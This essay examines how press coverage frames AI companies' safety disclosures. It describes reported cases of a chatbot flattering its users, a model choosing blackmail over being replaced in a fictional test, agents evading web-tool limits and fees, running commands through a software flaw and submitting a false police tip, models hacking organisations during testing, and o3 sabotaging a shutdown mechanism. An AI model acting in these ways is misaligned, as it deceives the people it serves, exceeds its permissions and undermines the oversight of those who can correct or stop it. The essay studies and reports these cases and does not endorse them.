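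Readers could not estimate from the post or the examples how likely they were to have received such an answer. OpenAI wrote that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, but that is only an upper limit on how many could have been affected. The post explained how users could adjust ChatGPT's behaviour with custom instructions. It did not advise people who had asked about a business plan or a medical decision that week to distrust the encouragement they had received, though they might still have been acting on it.

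OpenAI published a longer account on 2 May. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025), the company concluded that it should test for behaviour and personality problems as it would for any safety risk. This lesson is mainly for developers, since few lay users need to know how OpenAI decides to release an update. All users do need to know that a chatbot's approval is poor evidence that an idea is good.

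The flattery reached ordinary users, while the blackmail was aimed at a fictional person. Someone who saw only the headlines would still probably find the blackmail more frightening.

### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (published 9 October 2026) is harder to classify as either a test or ordinary use. It covers four kinds of behaviour: Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or fee that protected some data, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its web tool.

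Anthropic wrote that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". Some involved websites of US government agencies. The company did not name the organisations, because they had asked it not to and because it wanted to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

In the best-known case, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved killings. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the instructions, which prohibited logging in, creating accounts, buying things, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

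The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page contained no description of the killer. It left the name and contact fields empty, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, says the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators.

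The police also spoke to the press. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* described Anthropic's report as still to come, so its readers got the police's version first. Anthropic had not named the organisations, but the police identified themselves as one of them, and the coverage now included a location, a murder and an angry official response.

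Most of the headlines were about the tip, and few mentioned a test. Euronews' *Claude AI sent US police a false murder tip, authorities say* (2026) and The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) left it out, as did the CBS News and Fortune headlines. Futurism's headline for Landymore (2026), *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, used a stronger word than the police, who called the delay "unacceptable". Of these outlets, only Bot Mutiny, a small site about AI incidents, included the words "During a Test".

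Headlines for the same story also vary. The Winnipeg Free Press ran the Associated Press story under the headline *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026). Fortune's headline added a police quotation about real victims and grieving families. Nothing in the quotation was false, but it shifted attention from what the model did to how people felt about it.

Engadget's headline for Moon (2026), *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, attributed a stronger claim to the company than the one in its introduction. Many people would say that running commands through a software flaw is breaking in. Getting around a fee is not quite the same, and shortening a link is much less serious. Because Anthropic withheld names and details, outsiders have little evidence to judge which description of the government cases is fairer.

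### What "during a test" tells a reader

Adding "in a test" to every headline would have helped with the blackmail story. With the police tip, it could have misled people in the other direction, by suggesting that everything had happened in a simulation. Readers need to know who set the task and whether the surroundings were real:

| Case | Who set the task | Surroundings | People outside the company involved |
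|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Anthropic | Fictional company | None |
| Flattery | ChatGPT's users | Public product | An unknown number of users |
| Police tip | Anthropic | Real website | Philadelphia police |

An ordinary user is unlikely to ask Claude to invent tasks for random websites, but people do ask AI agents to browse and fill in forms, so the tip is more relevant to everyday use than the blackmail test was. A reader might reasonably conclude that an agent can submit things nobody asked it to, and that its instructions should explicitly forbid this.

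Reports on a more serious set of incidents, from July 2026, raise the same problem. PBS ran the Associated Press story as Chan (2026), *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Fortune ran its version as Chan (2026), *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*. PBS mentioned in its headline that the hacking happened during testing, while Fortune left this out and used a metaphor that suggests the model wanted to escape.

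In its assessment of the incidents, Anthropic wrote that the models kept to the exercises they were given and in some cases tried to stop, and that such attacks were unlikely in ordinary use. But it also reported that Claude Mythos 5 still attacked when researchers changed a transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real. "Broke out of its cage" is therefore a poor description of the model's aim, but it would also be wrong to conclude that Claude had merely mistaken reality for an exercise.

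The PBS version also reported that Anthropic had found the three incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. That is about one incident in 47,000 runs. The runs tested hacking ability, so the rate doesn't apply to everyday chats, but readers can see from it that the behaviour was uncommon even in those tests.

### From headlines to beliefs

Headlines show what people could have read but not what they came to believe. Many readers may assume that an AI company's strange stories come from tests. Others may forget the story within a day, or already distrust AI so much that it doesn't change their opinion.

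Hou and colleagues found that reading about severe risks from AI can change people's attitudes, but their participants spent far longer on the material than people spend on a headline.

To measure the effect of coverage, researchers could randomly assign people to read the BBC's headline, its full story, the three paragraphs from the system card, or nothing. They would then ask whether the blackmail happened to a real person, what choices the model had, and how likely a chatbot is to threaten someone who asks it for a recipe. If people who read the full story answered much better than people who saw only the headline, the headline would be the main problem. If both groups overestimated the risk equally, the story's caveats would not be helping readers judge it.

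Researchers should also measure separately what readers remember a few weeks later. Readers may forget the details that distinguish a test from ordinary use sooner than they forget the word "blackmail", so someone who understands an article correctly on the day can later remember something false.

### Specialists as intermediaries

A small group of people who read system cards closely act as intermediaries between the documents and the newspapers. Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who reviewed the version 5.2 card, also reviewed the card for Claude Opus 4 and its sister model in *Claude 4 You*. The review combines passages from Anthropic's texts with his own judgement. For instance, he praised Anthropic for activating stricter safeguards before it had proof that the model needed them, arguing that waiting for proof is the wrong way to handle a catastrophic risk.

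A news story rarely has room for this kind of argument. Readers of the review can compare the company's wording with the comment and disagree with either. But they have to know what a safety level is and why a company would have one, so most of them already follow AI.

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison often shares the source text with less comment. In one post, he called the card "so much fun" and copied its description of the blackmail test, including the fictional company and the instruction to think about long-term consequences. His readers saw test conditions that the headlines left out.

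Specialists also reach the public through reporters. When OpenAI published a post explaining the update that had made its model flatter users, the blogger Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin", but found it more notable that OpenAI had published an explanation at all. Several journalists planning stories about the problem had already contacted him, so his reading of the post could influence their articles, which would reach a much larger audience.

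This arrangement saves time, but it depends on a few people. If two or three widely read specialists overlook a result or share an opinion about a company, journalists who rely on them may miss the same result or adopt the same opinion. Specialists also write about what interests them. Someone who worries about loss of control will spend more time on the blackmail test than on how often a model gets medicine doses wrong, although dosing errors matter to far more users.

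### Is a critical audience enough?

If specialists read the documents carefully, perhaps the public doesn't need to. Jakko Kemper and Daan Kolkman, in *Transparent to Whom?* (2019), ask who should be able to see into an algorithm and conclude that nobody can hold it to account without a critical audience. They mean people who are able and willing to question what they are shown. Kemper and Kolkman treat such an audience as necessary, but one can build a stronger argument on their point:

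1. A system card needs enough readers who can judge it, such as researchers, journalists and regulators.
2. These readers find errors, omissions and dangerous results, and make them known.
3. The company expects this scrutiny, so it tests more carefully and fixes more problems.
4. Users get a better model, whether or not they have heard of the card.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert defends a similar position in Goldman's *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (2025), saying that "the people who need information on the model are people like me". The survey by Smith and colleagues partly supports the first step, because most builders and policymakers knew of system cards and most end-users did not. The third step resembles what happened when food makers changed their recipes.

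The argument is a good reason to publish long, technical documents, but it isn't evidence that they improve public understanding, because making a model safer doesn't make its users better at judging when to trust it.

In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford challenge even the claim about accountability, listing ten limits of transparency as an ideal. The two most relevant here are that people can see inside a system without understanding how it works, and that people who do understand it may have no power to change it. Ananny and Crawford also point out that an organisation can hide important facts by releasing a lot of information at once.

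The card for Claude Opus 4 illustrates the difference between seeing what a company does and having power over it. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, to examine an early version. In some situations, this version schemed and deceived at such high rates that Apollo advised against deploying it, even inside the company. Anthropic published the advice and said it had since greatly reduced the version's main fault, which was obeying harmful instructions too readily. But Anthropic had no results from the same tests on the final model.

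Apollo had access to the model and gave its advice before the release. Readers of the card saw the same finding only after the model was on sale. Even an expert who understood that Apollo's tests had not been repeated on the final version could not run them inside Anthropic or delay the launch.

Similarly, the Philadelphia police could not have discovered on their own that an AI model had written the tip. Once Anthropic told them, they understood what had happened, found the tip and criticised the delay in public. Anthropic did take some action, switching off live internet access in its internal evaluations while it checked its monitoring. According to Prokerala, the disclosures also prompted a White House directive telling AI companies to secure their systems. Anthropic had also briefed the White House directly, so it is hard to know how much the published report contributed.

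Ananny and Crawford's objection therefore weakens the second and third steps of the argument but doesn't refute them. Expert readers work best as a check on a company when some of them can demand more information or penalize it. In the GPT-4o case, the pressure came from ordinary users who disliked the product and didn't need a document to find the fault.

### Why companies disclose, and in what words

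Companies know that their documents will become headlines. A company that tests for blackmail and publishes the result may look worse than one that never ran the test. The BBC quoted Aengus Lynch, a safety researcher at Anthropic, as saying that blackmail appeared "across all frontier models", but the headlines were about one company's model. A reader could easily have concluded that switching to a competitor would be safer.

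Goldman reported a social media backlash against Anthropic's openness about its tests, and worried that the backlash would make other companies less forthcoming. This is plausible, but Goldman's two examples aren't evidence for it, because both happened before the blackmail headlines. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card in April 2025, and Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late.

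Companies also have reasons to disclose. Michael Gerstenhaber, who led Anthropic's AI platform, told Goldman that sharing safety standards pressures other laboratories to improve. A reputation for candour may attract customers and staff. A frightening result can also make a model look powerful, which may help sales. Publishing first also lets a company describe a problem in its own words before somebody else reveals it. Days after OpenAI opened a website about its own safety evaluations, for example, an outside group called Palisade Research announced that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in Palisade's tests.

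Those words are rarely neutral. In its October report, Anthropic called the incidents "unintended model actions" and classed most of them as "persistence", meaning that the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In ordinary English, persistence is usually a virtue. "Unintended" is accurate, since Anthropic didn't want the actions, but it doesn't indicate how serious they were. Engadget's "tried to break into" overstates some of the incidents if it is applied to all of them. Readers would learn more from a plain account of what the model did on each type of site.

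*System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* (Samadi, 2026) describes a similar danger in system cards. Companies control the documents about their own systems, and fluent safety language can give readers confidence that the evidence doesn't support. Samadi thinks the best cards let readers follow each step from a test to a risk rating to the release decision. Such cards would also let journalists check whether a reassuring sentence rests on one narrow test or several.

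Companies could make accurate coverage easier by writing short summaries themselves. The blackmail passage could have opened with a sentence that was accurate even when quoted alone: "In a fictional test that left it only two options, Claude usually chose blackmail over being replaced." Editors might still have preferred something more dramatic, but they would have had a headline-length sentence that included the fictional setting. Specialists could also have pointed to it when a later article described the fictional engineer as a user.
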